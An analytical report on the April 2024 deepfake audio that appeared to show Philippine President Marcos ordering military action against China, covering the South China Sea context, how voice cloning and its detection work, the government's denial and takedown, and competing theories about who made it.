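# The April 2024 Deepfake Audio of President Marcos Ordering Military Action Against China

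## What the recording said and why it was believable

In April 2024 a video spread on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook in which Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the president of the Philippines, seemed to order his armed forces to act against China. Marcos had given no such order. Someone had made the audio by voice cloning, which uses a model to generate new speech from samples of a person's voice, and combined it with photographs of Chinese ships. On 23 April the Presidential Communications Office (PCO), which speaks for the president, denied that the recording was real and called it a deepfake, meaning audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

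Dale de Vera, an assistant secretary at the PCO, described earlier fakes of Marcos as "just playful in nature", with the president singing and dancing, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Audio deepfake’ of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China*. The April recording dealt with a dispute in which Chinese water cannon had injured Filipino sailors a month before.

### The dispute in April 2024

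The Philippines and China have overlapping claims in the South China Sea. The Philippine government calls the parts it claims the West Philippine Sea. China claims almost the whole sea and rejects a 2016 arbitral ruling that found this claim invalid. In early 2024 much of the friction was at Ayungin Shoal, also called Second Thomas Shoal, where the Philippine Navy keeps a dilapidated, grounded ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, as an outpost that it has to supply by boat. On 23 March a China Coast Guard vessel used its water cannon on one of the supply ships, according to the state news agency report *‘Horrified’ Marcos seeks clarity on Duterte-China ‘secret deal’* (Esguerra, 2024).

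Filipinos were also arguing over whether Marcos's predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, had made a gentleman's agreement with China about the supply runs. Duterte's former spokesman Harry Roque said the two sides had agreed to keep things as they were, with the Philippines sending the ship basic supplies but no building materials. Rappler, a Manila news site, reported that Salvador Panelo, another Duterte-era official, denied that Duterte had made any such agreement. On 11 April, Duterte admitted agreeing with President Xi Jinping to maintain the status quo but denied conceding anything in secret (Valderama, 2024). The Chinese embassy said the incidents at the shoal happened because "understandings and agreements" no longer held.

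Before the fake appeared, listeners who followed the news that April had heard Marcos sound angry about the same subjects. On 10 April he told reporters that he was "horrified by the idea that we have compromised, through a secret agreement", the country's territory and sovereignty. He complained that nobody had briefed him when he took office and that no record existed. SunStar (2024) reported that two days later, in Washington, he asked what the Duterte administration had promised China.

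The recording also appeared after the government had announced Balikatan, the yearly joint military exercise of the Philippines and the United States, but before it opened on Monday 22 April. The exercise involved more than 11,000 American and 5,000 Filipino troops, along with Australian and French contingents, and part of it took place in the West Philippine Sea. Officials disagreed about whether the timing meant anything, and neither side offered evidence. ABS-CBN's *DICT, law enforcement agencies probe 'deepfake' Marcos Jr. audio* reported that the National Security Council believed the video was related to the exercise, which the council's assistant director general, Jonathan Malaya, insisted was "not a prelude to war". Dela Cruz's *Investigation* (2024) reported that a deputy director of the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center (CICC) thought the timing was a coincidence,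 since the exercise happens every year.

The 1987 Philippine constitution makes the president commander in chief, with power to call out the forces against lawless violence, invasion or rebellion. Zagrusvon (2025), in *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, a master's dissertation that reconstructs the affair from public traces, argues that this central command and the American alliance made a forged order dangerous. In 2023 the Philippines and the United States reaffirmed that their defence treaty covers an attack on either side's forces anywhere in the South China Sea. The argument is somewhat overstated, because the treaty does not cover attacks by Philippine forces, and soldiers do not receive orders through YouTube slideshows. The recording could mislead the public and, in a bad case, a foreign government trying to guess Manila's intentions.

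Part of that public was already interested in such material. On 1 April a YouTube video had suggested that Marcos had declared war on China and would expel its ambassador. VERA Files (2024), a Philippine fact-checking organisation, found that he had only signed an order creating a maritime council. Another video misrepresented his speech for the Day of Valor, a national holiday in April, as a declaration of war. These videos had to distort a real document or real footage, whereas a cloned voice let the maker of the recording have the president appear to announce military action himself.

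### How voice cloning works

Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe the usual pipeline, which has four steps.

1. The operator collects recordings of the target speaking.
2. A program called a speaker encoder turns them into a list of numbers that stands for the voice: its timbre and other traits that stay the same whatever the person is saying. Similar voices get similar numbers.
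3. The operator types a script. A model that has already learned from many other speakers takes the text and the list of numbers together and predicts how the sound should look, often as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy there is at each frequency from moment to moment.
4. A second program, the vocoder, converts that chart into a sound wave.

A voice-cloning system takes the words and the voice as separate inputs. Once it has the numbers that represent a voice, the operator can make that voice say anything, and can change the script and run it again in minutes. The survey *Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that zero-shot cloning needs only a short clip of a new speaker, with no retraining.

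Voice cloning was already cheap and commercially available in April 2024. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, describe the January 2024 robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician made it for $150 with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered instant cloning from $5 a month. Cloning has since become easier. In January 2026 the Qwen Team released a free model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, according to its *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026).

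A president's voice is about the easiest to clone. Sun and colleagues note that cloning systems are sensitive to noisy samples and often need more data for unusual accents or rhythms. Anyone can download hours of Marcos's speeches and interviews in English and Filipino, many recorded at a podium with a good microphone. The survey also mentions that multilingual systems can drift in style over long passages and where the speaker switches languages, which a large archive may not fix. The Marcos recording had both long passages and language switches.

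The tool used to make the recording has never become public. De Vera said only that someone had taken the president's voice and written a script for it. In GMA News' *What are deepfakes?*, Renato Paraiso of the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), the ministry for digital policy and cybersecurity, said that AI gathers voice samples from the internet and stitches them together. That is a fair description of speech synthesis in the 1990s, but current systems generate new audio. Atlas News (2024) suggested ChatGPT or Alibaba's EMO, without evidence. EMO is an odd candidate because it animates a portrait to match existing audio, and this video had no moving face. The detection company Deep Media (2024) rated the audio "64%+ Fake" and named no tool. That score alone would be weak evidence. The case that the recording is fake rests on the denial from the president's office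 and the absence of any such speech.

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people and tested the clones on about 600 listeners. One group heard a real clip followed by a clone of the same speaker, and took the two for the same person about 80% of the time. The other group was asked whether each clip was real or generated, and recognised the clones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the clips lasted five seconds on average, and the listeners didn't know the speakers. Longer clips were easier to judge, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another listening study, raises the possibility that a clone works less well on people who know the original voice well. Filipinos hearing two minutes of their own president had a better chance of detecting the fake than the volunteers did.

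Some listeners recognized the fake at once. Marites Vitug, a Rappler columnist, wrote that on first listen it was obvious the voice was not the president's. Atlas News noted breaks in the voice and a flat delivery that did not suit the words. Still, the person who sent Vitug the clip was asking whether it was real. The slideshow format made the fake harder to detect. An anti-scam campaigner advised the public to check whether the audio matches the mouth, whether the face is blurred and whether the eyes move, but those checks could not be used on this video because it showed ships instead of a speaker's face.

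### From "if necessary" to "attack China"

The original upload is gone. Zagrusvon searched five web archives and caches for the most likely YouTube pages and found no copies, so the recording's words survive only in press quotations and one long transcript. There was probably more than one recording. Police found several deepfake videos attributed to Marcos on a channel called Dapat Balita, and a second account of the same name had reposted them, according to *ACG boosts cyber patrols, tracks culprits behind PBBM 'deepfake'* (Caliwan, 2024).

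In the mildest version, which Rappler described on 23 April, the voice directs the "armed forces and special task groups" to act however they see fit should China "attack" the Philippines. That is hardly a call to war, since most governments would let their forces respond to an attack. The Daily Tribune's *Marcos never told AFP to act vs other countries, Malacañang says* (2024) gives the same account, but it also reproduces Rappler's notice about not linking to the video, so it is not an independent source.

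The South China Morning Post quoted another line, that "we cannot compromise even a single individual" just to protect what belongs to the country. The paper took this to mean that the president could no longer let Filipinos get hurt by China's actions. A listener probably would too, although read literally, the line is an argument for staying out of a fight.

The fullest text comes from VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte’s ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with China treason FAKE* (2024), a 10 May fact check based on a TikTok copy. The voice switches between English and Filipino, sometimes from one sentence to the next. In the surviving quotations, the line closest to an order is, in translation, "I told our brave soldiers, retaliate against China if necessary". The speaker then says that the country must "use our forces to stop this bullying". But he recounts an instruction already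 given, leaves someone else to decide what is necessary, and names no unit, place or time. This version is nonetheless more aggressive than the one Rappler described, because "necessary" is a lower bar than an attack and Manila was already accusing China of bullying.

The transcript then turns to Duterte. The voice says that officials will investigate the gentleman's agreement, calls it "a clear form of treason against our motherland", and wants the former president summoned to the Senate if need be. The quarrel was real and Marcos was angry, but he had said "horrified", never "treason". Senator Risa Hontiveros had already raised treason in a resolution filed more than two weeks before the clip circulated, which said that such a deal would be an act of treason if it proved true.

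The transcript also words the line about lives differently, with "the lives of our countrymen" in place of "a single individual". The phrases are too different for one to be a mishearing of the other. Either two recordings were in circulation or the script repeated the line with variations. The first is more likely, because police found several videos.

The unconditional order appears in the titles, but nothing like it appears in the speech that reporters quoted or transcribed. INQUIRER.net's *‘Deepfake’: PCO disowns clip of Marcos ‘attack order’ vs China* (2024) gives the caption as "Atakehin ang China! Inutos na atakehin, PBBM may go-signal na" (attack China, the order to attack has the go-signal of PBBM, meaning President Bongbong Marcos). Vitug saw a longer text of the same kind over pictures of Marcos and Xi with a warship behind them. It ended by announcing that the Philippines would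 now attack China.

Later accounts blurred the difference. Atlas News presented the caption as words spoken in the recording. The headline of TIME's *Philippines Says ‘Foreign Actor’ Behind Marcos Deepfake Urging Combat With China* (2024) is blunter than any surviving quotation, and the PCO's summary, that the fake had Marcos directing the forces to act against a foreign country, omits the conditions. The recording may have included a harsher sentence that nobody transcribed. On the surviving evidence, though, the voice threatened retaliation, so someone who saw the title without listening would have come away with the more alarming message that an attack was coming.

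### How far it spread

Nearly all the firm numbers come from VERA Files. The TikTok copy was dated 20 April and ran for two minutes and 14 seconds. Its text said that a bold statement by the president had just come in. It collected 149,900 likes and 11,800 comments before it came down. Re-uploads by one Facebook user drew 2,837 engagements in total.

No view count survives for the video on YouTube, where the PCO found it. Atlas News put the two Dapat Balita accounts at around 127,000 subscribers each, which looks like one figure counted twice, and a subscriber count is weak evidence of who watched a given video. Public counts also exclude private messages, and Vitug received her copy through Telegram.

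The 149,900 likes show that the recording reached a sizeable audience, but they don't establish how many people believed it. Some may have liked the sentiment or the joke, and some comments may have been warnings that the clip was fake. The totals also include activity after 23 April, since VERA Files found the video still gaining traction after the government's denial, so nobody can say how many people came across it before then. Zagrusvon does not estimate exposure or public impact because it had no repost chains or comments to work from.

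Beyond the Philippine government's own response, the reporting contains no sign that any military unit moved, that Beijing protested or that markets reacted. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, Chinese coast guard ships continued to obstruct Philippine patrols near Scarborough Shoal, another disputed reef, after the recording appeared. They had been harassing Philippine vessels well before then, and the entry does not connect the obstruction to the recording.

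## How the recording was denied and removed

The recording spread for about three days before the Philippine government responded publicly. Its denial was clear, and newspapers reported it within hours. The authorities were less effective at noticing the recording, and least effective at preserving a copy that people outside the investigation could later examine.

### Noticing the recording

The PCO has not explained how it learned of the recording. Its statement, which Rappler reproduced, begins with the stock phrase that the video "has come to the attention" of the office. Caliwan reported that the Anti-Cybercrime Group (ACG), the national police unit that traced the uploading channel, got a tip from a "concerned citizen" and then found the videos on Dapat Balita. The police gave no date for the tip. It is therefore unclear how much of the three days passed before officials knew about the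 recording, and how much they spent checking it and drafting a reply.

Officials could have found the recording sooner without special technology. Dapat Balita's titles had "CHINA" and "PBBM" in capital letters, and an official who searched YouTube for those words every morning would probably have seen them. Journalists missed the recording too, since the earliest news reports that Zagrusvon found all came after the PCO's statement.

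An agency could also screen videos automatically, but many of the alarms would be false. Suppose it runs 10,000 genuine clips of the president and ten fakes through a detector that classifies 99% of each correctly. The detector catches about ten fakes and raises about 100 false alarms, so roughly ten alarms in eleven are wrong. This error rate is tolerable if a person then listens to all 110 flagged clips. Zagrusvon recommends using such tools to trigger human review, never as proof.

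Zagrusvon found no sign that YouTube, Facebook or X had put a warning label on the recording. This is weak evidence that none did, because the search took place in 2025, after the pages were gone, and relied on press reports and screenshots. Facebook may not have had a suitable label, since its owner, Meta, planned to introduce "Made with AI" labels in May 2024 and its earlier policy covered only a narrow class of altered video.

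### Deciding that it was fake

Unlike outside fact-checkers, the PCO could quickly ask the president whether he had given the order, and the government knew whether the armed forces had received one. The PCO's denial is therefore strong evidence that there was no order. It is weaker evidence for the PCO's other claim, that someone had made the audio with generative AI, because a good impersonator or an editor splicing old speeches could also have produced a false order.

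Officials offered no technical evidence that the recording was fake. "It is not the president's voice," DICT undersecretary Jeffrey Ian Dy told reporters, according to ABS-CBN, but he cited no test. No forensic report from a Philippine agency has surfaced since. Asked about the government's preparations for the 2025 midterm elections, CICC director Alexander Ramos said his agency was looking for technology to detect deepfakes, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *DICT searching for anti-deepfake technology*. The denial seems to have rested on the government's knowledge that Marcos had given no order.

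The only published test is Deep Media's *Deepfake Detection Report* (2024), which labels the audio "Highly Likely Fake" because it scored 64% or more. Deep Media did not explain its method or identify which copy it tested. If the score is a probability, 64% would leave about a one-in-three chance that the audio was real.

A better test would have been possible, though not conclusive. An examiner can compare a suspect recording with the person's known speech, but cloned voices are designed to match that speech. Detectors therefore look for traces left by the cloning software. Developers usually train a neural network on many real and generated clips to recognize patterns associated with generated speech, such as unnaturally smooth pitch or odd energy at high frequencies. The network then scores each new clip, and the user decides how high a score counts as fake.

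Such a network learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, but a new generator may leave different ones. Biometric Update's *New studies warn of difficulty detecting audio deepfakes* describes a project that models real speech instead. It trains a network to group genuine recordings into tight clusters, with separate clusters for different recording conditions, and to push fakes away from them. A clip that falls outside every cluster is suspect, even if it came from an unknown generator, but a real speech recorded on a bad phone in a noisy street might also fall outside them.

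Social media makes deepfake audio harder to detect. YouTube compresses a video on upload, and a second platform compresses it again when someone reposts it, which can remove the fine detail a detector needs. Zagrusvon's review of research up to 2025 finds that detectors generalise poorly to unfamiliar synthesis systems. It cites Li and colleagues (2025) on the difficulty of updating a detector for new generators without losing its ability to detect older ones. Zagrusvon wants vendors to disclose how their tools perform on compressed and reposted audio, audio with background noise, and audio from generators released after the tools were trained, but Deep Media's report includes none of this information.

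Detection tools can give confusing results, as a later fake of Marcos shows. VERA Files' *Video of Marcos saying he has ‘a lot of dogs in Congress’* (2026) examined a Facebook video that appeared after a House committee dismissed two impeachment complaints against him. The fact-checkers sent it to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian group that runs suspect clips through several tools. Three audio detectors did not classify the voice as AI-generated, and some rated it "authentic". Hive's detector rated the video 98.5% likely to be a deepfake and located the tampering in the face.

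The detectors may have been right in all three cases. VERA Files noticed that the voice sounded more like Marcos's father, former president Ferdinand Marcos Sr., than like Marcos. If it came from an impersonator or an old recording, software had not generated it. An audio detector estimates whether software generated a voice, not whether Marcos spoke the words, so anyone who took "authentic" to mean that he did would have been misled.

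Audio tools sometimes work. Three identified the fake voice in a bogus investment advertisement featuring former vice president Leni Robredo, according to VERA Files' *Leni Robredo's 2024 interview AI-manipulated to promote trading platform*. But a face detector like Hive's would have been useless on the April 2024 slideshow. If the audio tools had disagreed, the government would again have had only its own word that the recording was fake.

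A politician who regrets a real remark can also call it fake. Zagrusvon proposes that the person's response should inform the assessment without determining it. The denial from Marcos's office was easy to believe because a real order to retaliate against China would have involved many other people, and none of them came forward.

### The statement of 23 April

The PCO posted its denial on Facebook on the evening of Tuesday 23 April, stating, "No such directive exists nor has been made". The office explained what a deepfake is and asked people to be careful about what they shared. It said it was working with the DICT, the National Security Council, an inter-agency cybersecurity committee and private companies.

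The PCO referred to China only as "a particular foreign country" and to the platform only as "a popular video streaming platform". Mangaluz (2024), in *Palace debunks viral deepfake video of President*, noted the same night that nobody had specified the video, and the PCO still had not identified it two days later.

The PCO did not explain why its statement was so vague. It may have wanted to avoid sending people to look for the recording, which is why Rappler refused to link to it. It may also have wanted to avoid putting out an official sentence about attacking China during a diplomatic dispute. Both would be sensible reasons, but several fakes were in circulation, and someone who had just heard one had to guess whether the PCO meant that one. The statement also covered only the supposed military order and left out the passage accusing Duterte of treason, which VERA Files had to rebut on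 10 May. A still image from the video stamped "FAKE" would have identified the recording without giving anyone a link.

News outlets soon identified the unnamed country as China. Manila Bulletin's *Malacañang warns public vs fake Marcos audio* (2024), which uses the name of the presidential palace for the government, appeared at 10:41 pm. INQUIRER.net published Mangaluz's report, which linked the fake to tensions with China, at 11:29 pm. ABS-CBN's *PCO refutes audio 'deep fake' of Marcos Jr* (2024) followed at 1:01 am the next day. The government's news agency relayed the statement at 8:33 am in Esguerra's *PCO warns vs. PBBM ‘deepfake’ asking AFP to act against another nation* (2024). By that evening, the South China Morning Post had named China in its headline.

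Zagrusvon treats that headline as Beijing's response and argues that the quotation marks around "audio deepfake" were meant to create doubt. This is unconvincing because the newspaper is based in Hong Kong and reported the denial prominently, and both ABS-CBN and the Philippine state news agency put quotation marks around the same word.

### How long the denial took

Zagrusvon dates the recording's first public appearance to between 20:00 on 19 April and 19:59 on 20 April, and the first official denial to 20:31 on 23 April. The denial therefore came between 72 hours 32 minutes and 96 hours 31 minutes after the recording first appeared.

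The recording's first appearance is hard to date because the original YouTube page no longer exists. Zagrusvon used vidIQ, a commercial service outside YouTube that tracks its channels and still had daily figures for Dapat Balita. vidIQ displayed its days in New Zealand time, four hours ahead of Manila, so the window for the first appearance starts and ends at 8 p.m. Manila time. In vidIQ's data, the channel gained about 1.24 million views on 20 April. On 21 April, its total fell by 957,551 views and its estimated earnings were zero. Both figures had returned to normal a day later.

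A channel's total views should normally only rise. They can fall when someone deletes a video or makes it private, or when YouTube removes views it considers artificial. Nobody outside YouTube knows which of these happened. Either way, the fall doesn't show when the recording was uploaded, although a deletion would mean it was online before the fall. The figures also cover the whole channel, which had 13 videos according to Atlas News, so they cannot support Zagrusvon's description of the 1.24 million views as the video's own.

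The video titles are better evidence. vidIQ listed four recent uploads, and Zagrusvon favours one whose title has Marcos ordering retaliation against China, but it is dated 21 April, outside Zagrusvon's own window. Only "Pilipinas, aatake na sa China! May go-signal na ni PBBM" (the Philippines will now attack China, PBBM has given the go-signal) is dated 20 April, and its title is close to the caption INQUIRER.net recorded. GMA News' *Social Media group files complaint over Marcos deepfakes* reports that in May 2024 a group of social media broadcasters complained to the police about a deleted upload called "Pilipinas Aatake na sa China". The report does not name the channel, but the title is a good match. Zagrusvon's window is therefore probably right, even though the title Zagrusvon prefers is the wrong one.

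The police said the Dapat Balita Facebook page was created in 2021. Zagrusvon gives the date as 19 April 2024, which would fit the window, but the conflict with the police account means it should not be treated as confirmation.

The time of the denial is also uncertain. Zagrusvon records the Facebook post at 00:13 "Pacific time" on 24 April and converts this to 20:31 in Manila. If "Pacific" means Auckland, where Zagrusvon was working, the correct conversion is 20:13, and the last two digits were probably transposed. If it means the west coast of the United States, the post went up at 15:13 Manila time on 24 April, long after newspapers had quoted it. Manila Bulletin's 22:41 report is consistent with either 20:13 or 20:31.

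VERA Files dates a TikTok copy to 20 April, which provides a check on the window. The check is not wholly independent, because Zagrusvon also used that date, but it does not depend on the vidIQ figures. The table gives the delay under different assumptions.

| First appearance (Manila time) | Denial | Response delay |
|---|---|---|
| Zagrusvon's window | 20:31 | 72 h 32 min to 96 h 31 min |
| Zagrusvon's window | 20:13 | 72 h 14 min to 96 h 13 min |
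| Any time on 20 April, from the TikTok date alone | 20:13 | 68 h 14 min to 92 h 13 min |
| One day after Zagrusvon's window, if the favoured title was the original | 20:13 | 48 h 14 min to 72 h 13 min |

The last row can describe only that YouTube upload, because a version was already on TikTok by the end of 20 April. "About three to four days" is a fair summary of the delay, and giving it to the minute is false precision. When Balikatan opened on 22 April, the fake order was online and had not yet been denied.

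### Taking it down

The Daily Tribune reported on 24 April that a version of the recording was still on YouTube after the denial, and Dy said that his department would have to contact the company about the account. The Dapat Balita channel was offline by 3:23 am on 25 April, when Manila Bulletin published *PNP-ACG probes into deepfake video of PBBM* (2024), but a second account with the same name had reposted the videos.

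Sidney Hernia, the head of the ACG, did not say whether YouTube or the owner had shut the first channel. He said his unit had asked for the channel's data to be preserved and the Facebook page to be deactivated. Atlas News reported that the police had asked YouTube and Facebook to deactivate the accounts and preserve the data, and that both companies complied. No other outlet confirmed this.

On 26 April, Patricia Kayle Martin, an official at the Presidential Communications Office (PCO), said that the deepfake videos had come down (Cervantes 2024, *PCO exec*). The next day, police spokesperson Jean Fajardo said that the ACG had taken down the audio and similar material from a different source (PCO, *PNP identifies possible source of deepfake PBBM audio*). The police cannot delete YouTube videos themselves, so the platforms presumably acted on a request.

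Those announcements were too optimistic if they meant every copy. On 10 May, VERA Files found that the original TikTok post was gone but other users had reposted the recording. Cervantes lists TikTok, Google, Meta and X (which the article wrongly describes as part of Meta) as general partners in the PCO's media literacy campaign, but no report gives a date on which anyone asked TikTok or X to remove the recording. Platforms can automatically block copies of a known file, as they do with copyrighted music, but none of the officials quoted in April mentioned asking for this.

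On 25 April, Wheng Hidalgo of the PCO said the government had already coordinated with Facebook, Google and other platforms to find the recording's maker, according to Mangaluz (2024) in *Foreign entities eyed in Marcos deepfake clip*. But on 30 April, a week after the denial, Ramos said the CICC, the country's cybercrime coordinating body, had first approached Google on 27 April and was still waiting for the account's registration details and logs, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC awaits Google's immediate data submission on Marcos deepfake audio*. Both accounts can be true, since different offices may have written to Google separately.

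### Keeping the evidence

The authorities had good reason to want the recording removed quickly, since more people might have mistaken it for a real order if it had stayed up. But removing it also cut off public access to the upload time, view count, comments and full audio. A preservation request does not restore that access, because the company is only asked to keep the data for investigators. If Google complied, the records may have been enough for the police, but Zagrusvon had to infer the upload date from a dip in channel statistics.

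The loss also means that nobody can now run a newer detector on the original upload or settle whether the voice ever spoke the unconditional order in the title. Siwei Lyu, a researcher in media forensics, told Poynter (2024) in March, a month before the recording appeared, that audio is hard to analyse without a digital copy. Rappler's decision not to link to the video was reasonable that night, but publishing the address would have given archivists a chance to save the page while it was still up.

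Zagrusvon recommends preserving the original file, account details, network of reposts, engagement figures and any takedown notices, and starting outside investigations during an incident. Most of this need not delay removal. A police officer could have downloaded the video and photographed the page in a few minutes before asking YouTube to act. The government could then have given the file to a university or fact-checking group for independent testing, and published a transcript with the upload time.

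In a later case, the ACG asked Facebook to remove a fake video of Marcos promoting a trading platform and preserve its "digital footprint" as evidence, according to SunStar's *PNP probes deep fake video of PBBM*. The ACG's director was confident of finding the video's maker, but he too was waiting for Facebook to reply.

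## Who made it: the foreign-actor claim and the other explanations

Nobody has publicly identified the person who made the recording. Between 25 and 29 April, Philippine officials suggested foreign hackers, a "foreign actor", an unnamed "possible source", someone in the south of the country and a lone individual. They published almost no evidence for these suggestions. The little that is known about the Dapat Balita channel fits a business seeking views better than a foreign government or Marcos's domestic opponents. The account records that could settle the question have never become public, so this is only a judgement of likelihood.

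### Five days of official statements

The most concrete lead came on 25 April from Sidney Hernia of the ACG. Caliwan reported that Hernia named Dapat Balita as an uploader and said the managers of the Facebook page of the same name had their "primary country or region location" in the Philippines and Pakistan. Facebook displays a label with that wording on pages, which gives countries but no names. Nobody has shown that the same people ran the YouTube channel.

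That day the PCO's Wheng Hidalgo raised the possibility of "foreign intruders" or hackers from another country, according to Mangaluz. She said "baka" ("maybe") and presented it as something the government would look into. She also found it alarming that the recording had appeared during Balikatan.

By 26 April the DICT suspected a foreign actor, according to Patricia Kayle Martin of the PCO. *'Foreign actor' seen behind BBM audio deepfake* (Flores, 2024) reports that she "did not elaborate". But in an interview quoted in Manila Bulletin's *Legal action awaits creators for 'deliberately' spreading deep fake video of Marcos*, she said investigators were looking at foreign hackers as well as local ones because deepfakes are hard to make and not everyone knows how. This is a poor reason, because voice cloning was already cheap and easy to buy.

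On 27 April police spokesperson Jean Fajardo announced a "possible source". The Presidential Communications Office quoted her as saying that the extent of "kaniyang" (his or her) involvement was still under investigation. The singular pronoun suggests that police had one person in mind. Martin had called the fake a deliberate attempt to sow discord, but Fajardo promised to hold those responsible to account "whether this is intentional or not".

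A day later David Suarez, a deputy speaker of the House of Representatives, said he suspected that the recording came from "somewhere in the south of the country". ABS-CBN News' *House leaders call for inquiry into 'deepfake' Marcos audio* (2024) noted that he gave no evidence and that Duterte comes from Davao City, in the south. Suarez had no announced role in the investigation, and millions of people in the south have nothing to do with Duterte.

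On 29 April Mary Rose Magsaysay, the CICC's deputy director, said that her agency was looking for a person and was not after China or any other country. "So obviously, it's a person, and not an AI", she said in Manila Bulletin's *CICC says it is looking into an individual behind Marcos' ‘deepfake’ audio* (2024), and so "you don't run after a whole country". This reasoning does not clear Beijing, because people also carry out state operations. She said the agency still had to find out who the person was and what platform they had used.

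The official statements conflict less than they seem to, because a foreign actor can be a person rather than a country, such as a freelancer in Pakistan. But no official said they meant this, and most readers abroad would have taken "foreign actor" to mean China.

Much of the coverage repeated that phrase and went no further. A Bloomberg story ran in TIME and, as *Philippines says ‘foreign actor’ behind Marcos Jnr deepfake urging military action*, in the South China Morning Post. Its first sentence changed Martin's "suspects" to "likely", and its headline dropped the doubt altogether. In May, after the CICC had said it was not pursuing a country, The Philippine Star's *Social media users charged over Marcos deepfake* still reported that the government thought a foreign actor was likely responsible. Zagrusvon writes that TIME connected the recording to Microsoft's research on Chinese AI disinformation,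 but the only connection in the article is a "Read More" link to another story.

### How old the Facebook page was

Zagrusvon and Hernia give different creation dates for the Dapat Balita Facebook page. Zagrusvon's date, 19 April 2024, is just before the recording appeared, which would suggest that somebody created the page for a single operation. Hernia's date is three years earlier, 19 April 2021.

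The date is almost certainly 2021. Zagrusvon attributes the 2024 date to an INQUIRER.net report and also cites Daily Tribune's *PNP-ACG hunts culprits behind Marcos’ deepfake video* (2024), but the Daily Tribune article quotes Hernia as saying 2021, as do Caliwan and Manila Bulletin. A slip would have been easy to make because the day and month match the week of the incident.

The page was therefore about three years old, and Hernia said that it kept posting fake articles and that commenters had noticed. This makes a purpose-built operation only somewhat less likely, because an operator can buy an old page or keep one in reserve. The YouTube channel's creation date matters more, but the police did not give it.

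### A foreign state

The suspicion of China rests mostly on motive. *Chinese media pushes 'Philippines as aggressor' narrative before viral Marcos deepfake* (Chi and Esteban, 2024) describes a months-long campaign in which Chinese state media cast the Philippines as the aggressor in the South China Sea. A recording of the Philippine president ordering retaliation would have suited that campaign. China also had a history of covert activity in the country. According to DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026), Meta and the research company Graphika identified Chinese Facebook accounts in 2020 that supported Duterte and spread pro-China messages.

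If Beijing had planted the recording to make Manila look aggressive, Chinese media would probably have promoted it as real. According to Zagrusvon, the Chinese portal Sina raised the question of whether Marcos had truly ordered an attack, but also reported the Philippine denial. This is weak evidence against a Chinese operation, because a covert campaign need not involve the open press.

Researchers did find evidence of Chinese involvement in spreading a different deepfake. In July 2024, Duterte's supporters circulated a fake video of Marcos appearing to take drugs. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China's high stakes and deepfakes in the Philippines* reports that a network of coordinated fake accounts on X and YouTube amplified the video. The institute judged the accounts very likely linked to the Chinese government, but this finding doesn't show who made the video. Nobody has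 published a similar analysis of the April recording.

Some commentary infers who is responsible from the theme of the material. Perry World House's *China's Disinformation Narratives in the Philippines* discusses YouTube videos claiming that Marcos had declared war, and concludes that China's campaign "clearly" seeks to cast doubt on his leadership. His domestic rivals also want to cast doubt on it, so the theme alone does not identify the source.

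None of the officials quoted in April named China as the maker. In May, however, the armed forces chief, Romeo Brawner, dismissed an alleged recording of a Philippine admiral talking to a Chinese diplomat as an apparent "malign influence effort from the Chinese Communist Party", according to GMA News' *AFP on China claim*. But in that case China had announced that the recording existed, so Brawner did not have to trace its source.

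The case for a state operation would be strong if Google's login records showed that the channel's operator had signed in from addresses that a known Chinese network also used, or if that network's accounts had been the first to share the video. Login records that showed no such link would not rule out a state operation, since a government can pay a local contractor.

### Opponents at home

Atlas News argues that a pro-Duterte group or individual was probably responsible, with Chinese help. It says the video used phrases typical of pro-Duterte and pro-China groups, and that several House members blamed the opposition. It infers Chinese help from how sophisticated the audio was.

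These arguments are weak. The article does not quote the telltale phrases, and politicians' accusations against their rivals are not evidence of who made a video. The argument from sophistication also conflicts with the audible flaws the article lists.

A better argument for suspecting Duterte's camp is that the audio's message fit its position on China. Marites Vitug wrote in Rappler that Duterte had long told Filipinos they must either talk to China or go to war, and a president ordering retaliation makes that choice look real. *Rewriting reality* (2025), from the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), describes a network of pro-Duterte vloggers who portrayed the Philippines as a weak nation that would lose if it kept challenging China. People in Duterte's camp therefore had a motive, and some of them had an audience on the same platforms as the audio.

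A Duterte supporter seems unlikely to have written the second half of the script, in which, according to VERA Files' transcript, the fake Marcos accuses Duterte of treason. The accusation might rally Duterte's base by making Marcos look vindictive. But on that reasoning, almost anything the fake Marcos said about Duterte would fit the theory that a supporter wrote it, so the script is no longer evidence for that theory.

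The suggestion of Chinese help needs separate evidence, because two groups can share a target or a talking point without working together. DFRLab found a Chinese and a domestic operation commenting on the same Philippine Facebook pages, and a profile from one even replied to a profile from the other, but DFRLab still described them as two distinct operations.

The police could test this theory by naming their "possible source". The name alone would not be enough, because even a Duterte supporter might have acted for money. Messages or payments from a political organisation would be much stronger evidence.

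### A channel chasing views

The strongest evidence about Dapat Balita is its own titles. Zagrusvon recovered four from 20 and 21 April. In two of them the Philippines attacks China or is about to. In the other two China drops bombs, or "mercilessly" destroys a Philippine ship. None of this had happened. Someone trying to portray the Philippines as the aggressor would be unlikely to claim that China had destroyed a Philippine ship. The titles are weaker evidence against a pro-Duterte channel, since all four would make people afraid of war. But they look most like the work of someone who had learned that war with China gets clicks and did not much care which side was shown as the attacker.

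This also explains the script, which combined two of the biggest stories in the country that month, the confrontation at sea and the gentleman's agreement. Someone who wanted an audience had no reason to leave out the passage on Duterte. Managers in two countries would also be normal for a small content business, although the location label can't show that the page was one.

vidIQ estimated that the channel earned only $9 to $27 on the day it gained about 1.24 million views, or roughly 0.7 to 2.2 cents per thousand views. Zagrusvon suggests that earnings were low because YouTube had limited advertising on the channel or was still reviewing it. The estimate comes from a model, not payment records, so it may be wrong. Even if it is right, the uploader could still have been motivated by money, since uploaders learn what a video earns only after posting it. Magsaysay proposed fame as another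 motive, saying that "bad people" like to target governments because it makes them famous.

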